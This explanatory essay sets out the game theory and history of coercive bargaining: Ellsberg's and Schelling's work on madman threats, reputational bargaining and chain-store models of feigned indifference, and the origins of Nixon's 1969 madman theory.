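# Madman strategies and feigned indifference as sources of bargaining power

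## How threats work, and why seeming mad or indifferent might help

Someone using a madman strategy tries to win concessions by seeming reckless or irrational enough to carry out a threat that would hurt everyone, including themselves. The target of a threat can feign indifference, since an opponent has little reason to threaten something the target doesn't seem to care about. Writers on war and diplomacy have focused mostly on the madman strategy, which owes its name to the American president Richard Nixon. The ideas are much older than Nixon, though, and also appear in wage talks, ransom demands and quarrels between parents and children.

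Modern interest in madness as a bargaining strategy began with a puzzle about nuclear weapons. A government might threaten an all-out nuclear attack if its enemy takes a small island. Once the island is lost, however, the attack cannot save it and would invite the government's own destruction, so no sane government would carry it out. The enemy can work this out too, so the threat does not frighten it, however terrible the weapons. In the late 1950s, a circle of strategists around Harvard University and RAND, a research institute in California, looked for ways to make such threats believable. A few of them noticed that the difficulty depended largely on the assumption that the government was sane.

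### The parts of a threat

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) defines coercion as the use of threats to make a target do what one wants. The threatener makes a demand and warns of harm if the target refuses. If the demand is not to do something, as when a government warns a neighbour not to invade, the threat is a deterrent. If the demand is to do something, or to stop doing it, the practice is called compellence. Pauly considers compellence harder, and cites evidence that stronger states have succeeded at it only 36 per cent of the time and that American threats have worked in 18, 29 or 31 per cent of cases, depending on how one counts.

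A threat's credibility is the target's estimate of how likely the threatener is to carry it out. Some threats are easy to believe. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a country that vows to fight if attacked is only communicating its incentives, since it would want to fight anyway. Credibility is harder to establish when the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, before or after the event, and makes it only to frighten the target. Madness, real or feigned, matters for threats of this kind.

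To deter, a threat must also contain a promise, usually an unspoken one. *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, a 2019 article by the political scientist Roseanne McManus, quotes Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" deters a person only if it also means "And if you stop I won't." Pauly distinguishes this promise, called an assurance, from a bribe or a reward, because the target gains nothing except an escape from the harm. He also gives an example of a threat without an assurance. Around the time of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, someone asked a senior official in Washington what Iran should learn from the war, and the official replied, "Take a number." The reply gave Iran reason to fear being next but no hint of how to avoid it.

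### Ellsberg and the one per cent

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that at times it is "a very wise thing to simulate madness" (quoted in McManus). Daniel Ellsberg, best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, developed the first full theory. In March 1959, as a junior fellow at Harvard, he gave a series of public lectures in Boston titled "The Art of Coercion".

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed text of a lecture from 10 March 1959, set up the game on which the argument depends. The victim can resist or comply; the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Punishing is normally costly, so a threat has a built-in implausibility, and Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. (Hitler, he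 added, managed the last by being irrational.)

How much plausibility does a threatener need? A target that thinks in odds will compare what it gets by complying with what it gets, on average, by refusing. At some probability of punishment the two are equal. That probability is the critical risk, and above it the target does better to comply:

critical risk = (value of unpunished refusal − value of complying) ÷ (value of unpunished refusal − value of punished refusal)

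Suppose the target values refusing and getting away with it at 100, complying at 90, and refusing and being punished at minus 900. The top of the fraction is 10, which is what the target loses by complying instead of getting away with refusing. The bottom is 1,000, which is what it loses if it is punished instead. The critical risk is therefore 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. At that risk, refusing is worth (0.99 × 100) − (0.01 × 900) = 90, the same as complying.

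The threatener therefore does not need to make war look likely. A target that sees no chance of war will refuse, but the same target should give way if it puts the chance at one in fifty. The worse the punishment, the less likely it has to seem. At minus 9,900, the critical risk falls to a tenth of 1 per cent. A larger demand requires a more believable threat. With the original punishment, the critical risk rises to 5 per cent if complying is worth only 50. All of these values are one side's guesses about the other, which is why Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art and lies outside the scope of logic.

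Sixteen days later, in "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg applied the argument to a leader who demands something of another state and threatens war. He held that when war would be very damaging, this blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". According to McManus's detailed account of the lecture, Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind.

One way to make a threat credible is to seem unpredictable, so that the target believes "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". That belief is enough to make the target give in if its critical risk, the highest risk of punishment it would accept rather than comply, is below 1 per cent. This fits Ellsberg's view that unpredictability is most useful against opponents who would tolerate only a very small risk of war.

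The other kind is a deviation from normal payoffs. Here the blackmailer is consistent, even rational, but he wants things that his opponent would not expect anyone to want, or does not mind things that everyone else minds. It helps him most to seem wholly indifferent to the costs of war, or unwilling to accept anything short of total victory. A leader who thinks war costs nothing has no reason to shrink from it, and the target's estimate of the danger can climb from 1 per cent towards certainty. (This indifference belongs to the threatener and concerns the price of carrying out a threat. A target who pretends not to value what the threatener might destroy is playing another game.)

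Ellsberg took his examples from Hitler. He thought Hitler relied on unpredictability when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, and on abnormal payoffs in the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* covered the fourth lecture of the series, in which he compared the Munich conference with the Soviet threats to Berlin at the time.

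Ellsberg described the madman strategy as a danger and did not recommend it. In his memoirs he wrote that he had never thought it "remotely advisable under any circumstances", and he told McManus by email that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave. He may have been recasting his earlier views, but the historian Jeffrey Kimball reached a similar conclusion about the whole circle in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* As far as he could discern, none of these strategists advocated in the late 1950s what Nixon later practised.

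### The target's side of the sum

Ellsberg said that perceived madness could help either the leader making a threat or the leader being threatened. A threatener who seems mad raises the target's estimate of the chance of punishment, while a target who seems indifferent raises the threatener's estimate of the critical risk.

In the same case, suppose the target persuades the threatener that punishment would hardly hurt, so that the threatener thinks the target values punished refusal at 50, when the true figure is minus 900. He then calculates the critical risk as 10/50, or 20 per cent. A one-in-fifty chance of war would have been enough to frighten this target, but the threatener now thinks he needs a chance greater than one in five. If he comes to believe that the target values punished refusal at more than 90, the critical risk by his calculation exceeds 100 per cent, which means that even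 certain punishment would not make the target comply. He may then decide not to make a threat.

Schelling described how the potential victim of a threat can defend himself. The victim may change his incentives, or misrepresent them, so that he seems likely to gain even if the threatener carries out the threat. He may also seem unable to understand a threat, or too obstinate to heed it. In each case, Schelling expected the threatener to give up the threat because carrying it out would hurt him and achieve nothing. Schelling added that the victim must appear obstinate before the threatener commits himself, because "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat that the threatener can no longer withdraw. Both sides then lose, and the victim's losses are no smaller for the pretence, which changes only what the threatener believes.

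The two pretences also require different evidence. Someone feigning madness must convince others that he would do something extraordinary, while someone feigning indifference must convince them that he does not care about something, though he may have spent years showing that he does.

### When it pays to be unreasonable

Ellsberg's lectures were slow to reach print, and Schelling made the general idea famous. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he joked that no handbook on the pure theory of blackmail seemed to be available, and credited Ellsberg in a footnote with making progress on one. He also made a broader claim, that many of the attributes of rationality "are strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations", so a perfectly rational person may want to be, or to seem, less rational. People often call this the rationality of irrationality.

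In one of Schelling's examples, a stranger on the doorstep threatens to stab himself there unless he is given $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a careless attitude to injury, by instinct or on purpose. This forces the staff to take seriously a threat like "I'll cut a vein in my arm if you don't let me", and it also makes any punishment the staff might threaten less effective. These two advantages are easy to conflate. Schelling compared his own small children to Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, because threats had little effect on either.

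Schelling also considered defences against extortion. A rich man might protect himself by drugging his brain, having a court impound his assets, or breaking the hand with which he signs cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Such a law could protect potential victims, though it looks cruel to them, because a pirate gains little by threatening people who cannot pay. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling gave mental patients and an anarchist fanatic as further examples and, as McManus quotes him, called it a paradox of deterrence that "it does not always help" to seem fully rational and in control of oneself.

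Several of these cases do not involve madness. A sane person has other ways to make a ruinous threat believable.

Commitment means visibly giving up the freedom to back down. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The buyer is still as rational as before, but his incentives have changed. An army commits itself in the same way when it burns the bridges behind it.

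Delegation means handing the decision to someone with different incentives or fixed instructions. A private motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may well be bluffing, but Schelling noted that an insurance company's threat is stronger because the company has a reputation to keep for the next thousand accidents. Union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks do something similar, since they can then truthfully tell management that the members would throw them out for accepting less.

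Schelling also described what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Rather than saying he will start a general war, the threatener takes steps, such as sending troops into a limited war, that may lead to a general war whether he wants it or not. The journalist Michael Kinsley, a former student of Schelling's, recalled a classroom version that History News Network reprints. Two people stand chained together at the edge of a cliff, and a prize goes to whoever holds out longer. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and a threat to run a 60 per cent chance of falling might be credible.

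The arithmetic is the same as for Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer. If the critical risk is 1 per cent, a small chance of disaster is all the threatener needs, and Schelling showed that the best threat of this kind barely exceeds the minimum, because the threatener also bears the risk. If he threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the enemy goes ahead regardless, he still has nineteen chances in twenty of escaping it. The difference is the source of the chance. For Schelling it came from accidents, false alarms and other events outside the threatener's control, and the dancer on the cliff can be entirely sane. The political scientist Rose McDermott puts more weight on leaders themselves. Her work on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship holds that human emotions can also bring chance into bargaining, which makes a risky situation harder to distinguish from a rash leader.

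Feigned madness is harder to prove than a real commitment because, as Schelling observed, it is easier to prove something true than something false. The house buyer can show the seller his signed bet, but a sane man has no comparable evidence that he is mad. Schelling allowed that a threatener might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but added that this option is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful.

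### Four ways of seeming mad

People can seem mad in many ways, some of which help and some of which do not. McManus divided each of Ellsberg's two kinds of madness by whether the leader seems mad only about certain issues or in certain circumstances (situational madness) or about everything, all the time (dispositional madness), which gives four types. She based the types on what opponents expect a leader to do, not on medical diagnosis, and illustrated them with four case studies, including Hitler and the Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi.

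| How the leader seems mad | What opponents expect | McManus's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences, situational | Will pay any price over one issue, such as a historic region, and is moderate about the rest | Helpful |
| Departure from weighing consequences, situational | Usually calculates, but may lash out in anger at a provocation | Potentially helpful |
| Extreme preferences, dispositional | Never minds war, or always wants more | Harmful |
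| Departure from weighing consequences, dispositional | May attack at any time, from a mood or a delusion | Harmful |

A threatener gains most from an obsession with a single issue. Opponents who believe in the obsession expect him to fight over that issue, and they can give way without much fear that he will soon demand something else. A hot temper helps less, in McManus's view, because some opponents who would yield if war were certain will risk defying a leader who only might lose his temper.

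How much less it is worth depends on Ellsberg's critical risk. If opponents see a 5 per cent chance that the hothead will attack when defied, he does as well as the fanatic against a target whose critical risk is 1 per cent, because both pose a greater risk than that. Only the fanatic gets his way if the target's critical risk is 20 per cent. Unpredictability therefore looks strongest where the demand is small and the possible punishment enormous, and it should do much worse in ordinary disputes over tariffs or borders.

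### Why a threat needs an assurance

The two harmful types fail because a target that complies may still be attacked, whereas the simple formula assumes it is safe. Somebody who is "at least 1% likely to do anything" is presumably also at least 1% likely to attack a target that has just given him what he asked for.

In the earlier example, suppose that punishment leaves the target at minus 900 whether or not it has complied. If the leader attacks 5 per cent of the time when defied and never otherwise, the target gets 50 on average by refusing and 90 by complying, so it complies. If the leader is instead mad about everything, with a 5 per cent chance of attacking whatever the target does, refusing is still worth 50 but complying is worth only 40.5, so the target should refuse. The leader is more dangerous than before but has lost all his leverage, because a target responds to the difference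 between the risk of refusing and the risk of complying, and the two are now equal. Schelling's image of a watchdog whose readiness to bite burglars goes along with a readiness to bite innocent passers-by fits this case, though he was considering the drawback for the dog's owner.

The main worry with dispositional extreme preferences is future demands. An insatiable leader who expects to lose little from war can make a believable threat today, but the target cannot trust him to stop at today's demand, and each concession may leave it weaker when the next one comes. McManus cites a formal model she developed with Andrew Kydd in which smaller losses from war can make peaceful coercion harder for this reason. A target that thinks war is coming anyway may prefer to fight now, before the leader grows stronger. McManus allows that a target might still comply to buy time, so she predicts a handicap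 rather than certain failure.

Sane threateners have a milder form of the same problem. Pauly calls it the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. A target may doubt that conceding will spare it if one punishment backs several demands, if only one of several threateners would be satisfied, or if it fears that a concession will reveal some new misdeed and bring new threats. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and so saw no point in giving way. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) wrote in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the subject had only recently begun to get the attention it deserves. The theorists of the 1950s thought much more about threats.

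An assurance need not be perfect. Pauly grants that targets will accept a larger risk of unprovoked harm to avoid a more severe punishment, so a frightening leader whose assurances are doubtful may still gain something. But a leader who wants to benefit from seeming mad has to seem dangerous only to those who refuse him, and it is hard to give that impression by raving.

McManus's four predictions concern leaders whom opponents already believe to be mad. She assumed that opponents know what sort of leader they face, and left for later research whether a sane leader can deliberately gain a reputation for madness.

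## Game-theory models of the bluff

A bluff can work only if opponents are unsure what the bluffer is like. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have studied bluffing with models in which a player is probably rational but has a small chance of being a commitment type, who sticks to one course whatever the consequences. Only the player knows which he is. A rational player can imitate the commitment type, and his opponent knows that he has reason to. Theorists use the models to work out how often he should do so and what he gains.

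Reckless threateners and indifferent targets need separate models. A threatener who hopes to seem too stubborn to back down may meet an opponent trying to do the same, and each then holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. A target who feigns indifference is more like someone who expects a series of demands and refuses the early ones in the hope of preventing the rest.

### A contest of stubbornness

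*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds inflexible bargainers to a standard model of two people dividing a sum of money. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of the work that followed, derives the main result in a few lines.

Two players have a dollar to divide. The first demands a share a₁ and the second a share a₂, and since the shares add up to more than a dollar, one player must give way. Whoever gives way gets what the other's demand leaves, so if the second gives way, he gets 1 − a₁. Both prefer to get money sooner, and the yearly interest rates r₁ and r₂ measure their impatience. Each may also be stubborn, meaning he never gives way.

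Consider a rational second player deciding whether to hold out a little longer. He could have 1 − a₁ now, so waiting costs him r₂(1 − a₁) a year in lost interest. He waits because the first player may give way, which would bring him a₂ instead of 1 − a₁, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. If the first player gives way at a rate of λ₁ a year, this hope is worth λ₁(a₁ + a₂ − 1) a year. If the hope were worth less than the interest, the second player would give in at once. If it were worth more, he would certainly hold out, and the first player would gain nothing by waiting for him. Both can go on waiting only if the two amounts are equal, and this fixes the rate:

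λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The second player's rate, λ₂, is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The first player's rate depends on the second player's impatience because the first has to give way just often enough to keep the second willing to wait, and a more impatient player will wait only if the other is more likely to give way soon.

Suppose both players demand 60 cents and discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and that the first has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn and the second a 1 per cent chance. Each then gives way at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 0.2 a year. As time passes without a concession, each looks more likely to be stubborn, because some rational players would have given in by then. This probability grows by a compound 20 per cent a year, so it would take about 15 years to climb from 5 per cent to certainty, and about 23 years from 1 per cent.

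However, both players must become certain on the same day that the other is stubborn. A rational player who became certain of this would give in at once, so no rational second player can still be holding out after year 15. The second player therefore has to make up the difference at the start by giving in immediately with probability 0.8. Out of 100 second players, one is stubborn and 80 give in immediately. The stubborn one is then 5 per cent of the remaining 20, and the players are level from then on.

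The first player can expect 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 56 cents, and the second can expect 40 cents. The other 4 cents are lost to delay. If both had started with a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, neither would have given in at once, each could have expected 40 cents, and 20 cents would have been lost to delay. The first player's stronger reputation therefore gains him 16 cents, all of it from reduced delay, and leaves the second player no worse off than in an even contest.

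The small size of the doubts hardly matters in this example. If the chances of stubbornness were 0.05 and 0.01 per cent, the second player would still give in at once four times in five, because only the ratio between the chances counts when the concession rates are equal. When the rates differ, small doubts help whoever asks for less. Suppose one player demands 60 cents and an equally patient opponent demands 55. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, the greedier player gives in at once with probability 0.40. If each chance is one in a million, the probability rises to 0.78, because the contest lasts longer and the modest player's reputation grows faster throughout. Abreu and Gul found that if players can imitate many different demands, the delay disappears and patience alone decides the shares as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. A player who discounts the future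 at 10 per cent a year then gets two-thirds of the dollar when facing one who discounts it at 20 per cent.

A bluffer in this model must not look flexible. Abreu and Gul showed that when both sides can make offers often, a player who does anything a stubborn type would not do has in effect conceded. If he offers to split the difference, he reveals that he is rational, and an opponent who may still be stubborn has good reason to wait for the rest. Levin (2006) observes in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* that a patient player who is the only one able to build such a reputation tends to dominate. When both players can build one, neither wants to be the first to admit to being rational, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

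Schelling's bargainers commit themselves on purpose, whereas Abreu and Gul's stubborn types are stubborn by nature. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Shinsuke Kambe that is closer to Schelling. Both players start out rational, but each may get stuck with his demand after making it. Given this risk, they choose compatible demands and agree at once. If they are equally patient, the player more likely to get stuck gets the larger share. With chances of 5 and 1 per cent, for example, they split a dollar into about 61 and 39 cents.

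A reputation for stubbornness is harder to keep up if a genuine fanatic would do something that the bluffer avoids. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) gives one player the option of forcing a decision by a third party, such as a court, and lists war among the possible applications. A player with a sound case takes the option whenever it comes up. A player without one can bluff by taking it too, at the risk that the opponent will let the case go ahead. The option can help a bluffer, but it can also hurt him, because each day he doesn't use it is evidence that his case is weak. When hardly anybody has a sound case, the option never helps its owner. A leader who has threatened war for years, and passed up many chances to start one, may look like a bluffer for the same reason.

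Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) found in *Bargaining and reputation* that people imitate stubborn types in the laboratory.

### The chain store

The usual model of a player who pretends not to mind a loss comes from business economics. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both.

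The economist Reinhard Selten considered a chain store that faces a potential rival in each of several towns, one town at a time. He showed that the chain's threat of price wars should fail if everyone knows it would rather share a market than fight. In the last town, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market. A price war in the second-last town is therefore pointless, because the last rival will enter anyway. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every rival enters. The result is called the chain-store paradox because real firms seem to fight early rivals to discourage later ones.

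Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that dislikes them then has a reason to fight, because sharing a market even once would reveal its dislike, and every later rival would enter. If a rival would enter unless a price war were more than 50 per cent likely, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

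### A target who may not care

The same reasoning can apply to extortion, although Kreps and Wilson did not discuss it. The example below uses their model with invented numbers. The target of the threats replaces the chain store, and the threateners replace the rivals.

A threatener says he will destroy an orchard unless the target pays him 10. A target who cares about the orchard values it at 15. Destroying it costs the threatener 2, but he always does it if the target refuses. Threateners believe there is a 10 per cent chance that the target is truly indifferent, and an indifferent target never pays. Later threateners see how the target answered earlier demands. Each demand concerns a different orchard, so destroying one does not prevent later threats.

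If there will be only one demand, a caring target pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 15. The threatener gains 10 if the target pays and loses 2 if he refuses. If the probability of refusal is q, the threatener expects to gain 10 − 12q, so he makes the threat when q is below 10/12, or about 83 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of refusal, he expects to gain 8.8. Feigned indifference does not help the target here, because the threatener has already committed himself by the time the target can refuse.

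When a target faces two demands in turn, refusing the first might deter the second threatener. Refusal leaves a caring target 5 worse off than paying, but saves him 10 if the second threatener then stays away. The bluff can work only if few caring targets try it. Imagine 100 targets, of whom 10 are indifferent and 90 care. If no caring target ever refused, a refusal would prove indifference and the second threatener would stay away, so every caring target would want to refuse. If they all refused, a refusal would prove nothing and the second threatener would go ahead. In equilibrium, 2 of the 90 caring targets refuse, or about 2.2 per cent. Since 10 of the 12 refusals then come from indifferent targets, the second threatener believes that a target who has refused is indifferent with probability 10/12, exactly the point at which a threat stops being worthwhile. He stays away half the time,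 which is just enough to offset the caring target's loss from refusing the first demand. The first threatener faces only a 12 per cent chance of refusal, so he makes his demand without much worry.

A longer series of demands can deter threateners from the start. A threat is worth making only if the chance of refusal is no more than 10/12, so if the target refuses such a threat, the probability that he is indifferent rises by a factor of at least 12/10. Starting from 10 per cent, it can rise in this way about a dozen times before it passes 100 per cent, which limits the number of profitable threats that a target can refuse. When more demands than that lie ahead, a caring target has enough to gain from refusing that threateners expect him to refuse, and they do not begin. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this happens if the prior probability of indifference exceeds (10/12)ⁿ, where n is the number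 of demands ahead. With a prior of 10 per cent, it takes thirteen demands, because (10/12)¹² is 11.2 per cent and (10/12)¹³ is 9.3 per cent.

The number depends heavily on what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat:

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Chance of refusal needed to deter a single threat | Demands needed if the prior is 10% | Demands needed if the prior is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
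| 10 | more than 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | more than 83% | 13 | 26 |
| 0.1 | more than 99% | 232 | 463 |

If a threatener loses almost nothing by destroying things, it can keep carrying out its threats after each refusal in the hope that the target eventually gives in. The target's bluff is then believable only if it faces a very long series of future demands. The last row therefore matters most for a growth maximiser, an opponent that wants only more resources and may lose little by destroying things it can't use. The prior matters much less. Cutting it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only doubles the number of demands needed, while cutting the threatener's loss from 2 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about 18.

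A successful bluff of this kind leaves no refusals to observe, because no one makes a demand. With 100 possible demands and a cost of 2, the first 88 threateners stay away. The 89th makes his demand because a target who cares, with so few threateners left to deter, would refuse only 71 per cent of the time. Once any demand reveals that the target cares, all the remaining threateners collect.

### Where the bluff of indifference breaks down

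The simple formula applies only if the orchard is worth less than twice the demand. If the orchard is worth 15, a target who cares about it loses 5 more by refusing than by paying, and warding off one later demand saves him 10. If it were worth 100, he would lose 90 more by refusing, and would have to ward off more than nine later demands to come out ahead. Kreps and Wilson found that threateners still hold off in this case if the series is long enough, though play near the end is more complicated. Even so, a target who values something far more than its ransom loses heavily if anyone calls his bluff. A person with only one such orchard cannot bluff this way, because the first refusal leaves him with nothing to protect.

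The target must also care about the future. In the illustration, with one demand each year, a target who values his orchard pays the first threatener if he gives next year's losses less than a third of the weight of this year's. Refusals must be public as well, because a target who refuses in private loses his orchard without changing what other threateners believe about him.

Another condition is that each threatener judges his demand by itself, as if he expected to make only one. Kreps and Wilson showed that having a single threatener return repeatedly changes nothing if the target knows exactly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. He might seem to have reason to accept a few early losses to find out whether the target will pay later, but the target can count on him to stop when threats no longer benefit him.

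The result changes if the threatener may also be a commitment type, who makes threats even when he is sure of a refusal, perhaps because he enjoys destruction. The threatener then also has a reputation to build. An ordinary threatener can accept a loss to test the target by carrying on after a refusal, which makes him look relentless and returns the two sides to a contest of stubbornness like Abreu and Gul's. Kreps and Wilson derived a formula for which side starts ahead when the demands are small and follow one another quickly. With the numbers in the illustration, a caring target with a 10 per cent chance of being indifferent starts behind if there is more than about a 0.3 per cent chance that the threatener is relentless. The target gives in at once with a probability of about 37 per cent if that chance is 1 per cent, and about 67 per cent if it is 5 per cent.

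The threatener has this advantage because he loses only 2 when a threat is refused, for a chance at 10, while the target loses an extra 5 with each refusal, for a chance to save 10. The target also loses more by keeping up a pretence. Thirteen demands are therefore enough against a crowd of strangers but may be no protection against one persistent opponent who seems capable of anything.

Threateners can also test a target by choosing what to demand. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) models a buyer who does not know whether a seller's production costs are high or low. The buyer can offer a price between the two possible costs. A high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so he can sincerely refuse, while a low-cost seller is tempted to settle. The buyer makes such an offer only if the two costs are far apart and the seller is likely enough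 to have the low one, and learning the seller's cost this way delays agreement. A threatener might similarly demand a sum so small that anyone who cared at all would pay it. The model concerns trade rather than threats, but the parallel suggests that a target feigning indifference should expect small demands as well as large ones.

Kreps and Wilson report a point by the economist Paul Milgrom that is more encouraging for a target whose attachments are well known. A reputation can survive even if every opponent knows the truth, provided that the opponents are not sure the others know it too. A threatener who knows that the target loves his orchards may still expect him to refuse, because the target wants other threateners to think he is indifferent. The bluff fails completely only when everyone knows the truth, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

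### Feigned craziness in a single crisis

In the chain-store model, a reputation is valuable because many encounters follow. A leader who feigns madness during one dangerous crisis may have no later encounters in which to benefit from it. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo 2015) models this situation and finds that the pretence often gains the leader nothing.

In their introductory example, Country A can attack Country B or keep the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A can agree to an armistice or launch a total war. Surrender is worth 1 to B, an armistice 1.1, and total war 0. A sane leader of A would always choose the armistice. If B were certain that A's leader was sane, B would retaliate, so the leader would do better to keep the peace. A crazy leader always attacks and always responds to retaliation with total war.

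By Ellsberg's formula, B's critical risk is (1.1 − 1) ÷ (1.1 − 0), or about 9 per cent. Suppose only 10 out of 1,000 leaders are crazy, and all 10 attack. If no sane leader ever attacked, B would assume every attacker was crazy and surrender, which would tempt sane leaders to attack. If all 990 sane leaders attacked, only 1 per cent of attackers would be crazy and B would always retaliate. In equilibrium, 100 sane leaders attack. The 10 crazy leaders then make up about 9 per cent of the 110 attackers, which is B's critical risk, and B retaliates about 91 per cent of the time.

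A 1 per cent doubt about the leader's sanity thus produces a war about 10 per cent of the time, and in roughly nine out of ten of these wars both leaders are sane. The sane leader gains nothing from bluffing, because B retaliates just often enough to make attacking worth exactly as much to him as peace. If B retaliated any less, he would be tempted to bluff more. Acharya and Grillo call the strategy payoff-neutral. B, however, is worse off than it would be without the bluffing.

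Ellsberg's argument leaves out how the target's estimate of the danger falls when sane blackmailers imitate mad ones. A target that understands the incentive to bluff will discount a display of madness until it is no more effective than an ordinary threat.

Bluffing does work if the leader is already thought likely enough to be crazy. In the same example, suppose 10 per cent of leaders are crazy. Even if every sane leader attacks, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of being crazy. That exceeds B's critical risk, so B always surrenders. If the figure were 1 per cent or even 9 per cent, a sane leader would gain nothing by bluffing. Acharya and Grillo's full model, in which either leader may be crazy and B can offer a settlement, has similar thresholds. When both leaders are very probably sane, each bluffs some of the time and A gains nothing by it. When B's leader is likely enough to be crazy,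 a sane leader of A does not bluff, for fear of facing a real madman.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, a leader whom others think sane has two opposing incentives. Under what they call the reputation motive, the leader must imitate madness sparingly, or nobody will believe it. Under the defence motive, the leader must stand up to the other side more often, because otherwise the other side would bluff all the time. Sane leaders therefore do not necessarily behave less aggressively when there are fewer crazy ones.

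These results depend on what "crazy" means. Acharya and Grillo's crazy leaders choose the more aggressive action whenever they have a choice, but A's crazy leader will accept a generous settlement that leaves B better off than an armistice after a war would. If he demanded more, B would never offer it, and sane leaders would gain nothing by imitating him.

### Where the real fanatics come from

All of these bluffs depend on some people really being stubborn, crazy or indifferent, since otherwise there would be nobody to imitate. The models assume a probability that such people exist, and Kreps and Wilson admitted that this probability cannot be derived from game theory. They also suspected that an analyst could get almost any result from a long enough game by cleverly choosing the players' initial doubts.

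Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, offer one account of where genuine toughness might come from. They assume that people's feelings about conflict can differ from their material interests, and that those who gain more resources leave more offspring. Being "irrationally" tough wins better bargains but leads to more wasteful conflict. In their model, evolution favours some bias of this kind, which inevitably leads to conflict.

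The tough bargainers in this model really do value conflict differently than their material interests would suggest, and they fight when a bluffer would back down. The result therefore supports the idea that recklessness can be profitable, but it offers little evidence on whether a calm person can profit by acting reckless. It does make the bluffer's position more plausible, because if a population contains some people who are tough beyond reason, an opponent can never be quite sure he is not facing one.

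### The promises built into the models

Abreu and Gul's stubborn bargainer demands nothing more once he has his 60 cents, and the threatener in the extortion example leaves the orchard alone once the target has paid. In both models, meeting the demand is certain to end the matter, and the results would change if it were not. Suppose the threatener destroys the orchard with probability x after taking the money. A target who cares about the orchard then loses 10 + 15x on average by paying and 15 by refusing. If x is greater than 1/3, he should refuse even a single demand, although he has no reputation to protect.

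Andrew Kydd and McManus examined when assurances are needed in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), the formal model mentioned earlier. They assume two states that can settle a dispute by agreement or go to war. There is usually a range of settlements that both prefer to war, and a threat can get a state a better settlement within that range by raising the least it will accept, so threats are useful in most disputes. Assurances matter only where war would break out without them, either because the states place too little value on compromises between total victory and total defeat, or because power is shifting and a state that concedes today will be weaker tomorrow. The model also allows for false assurances, which a state gives without intending to keep them. Kydd and McManus apply it to the Sudetenland crisis and Cold War Europe.

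Cebul and colleagues argue that a more powerful threatener makes more credible threats but less credible assurances, and that only a reputation for restraint towards those who have complied can make both credible. A threatener builds that reputation by keeping its promises when its demands are met, which is difficult to do while maintaining a reputation for madness.

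## Nixon's attempt to seem mad in 1969

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam and the peace talks in Paris had stalled. He wanted the North Vietnamese government in Hanoi to pull its army out of South Vietnam as the Americans left. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, spent much of the year trying to frighten Hanoi into agreeing, or to frighten the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, into pressuring it. Many of the American records are now public, including those in the National Security Archive's 2023 collection *The Movement and the "Madman"*, which draws on research by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball.

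The phrase "madman theory" comes from *The Ends of Power*, the memoir of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Haldeman recalled a walk on a beach during the 1968 election campaign. "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob," Nixon told him, and explained that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war. His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

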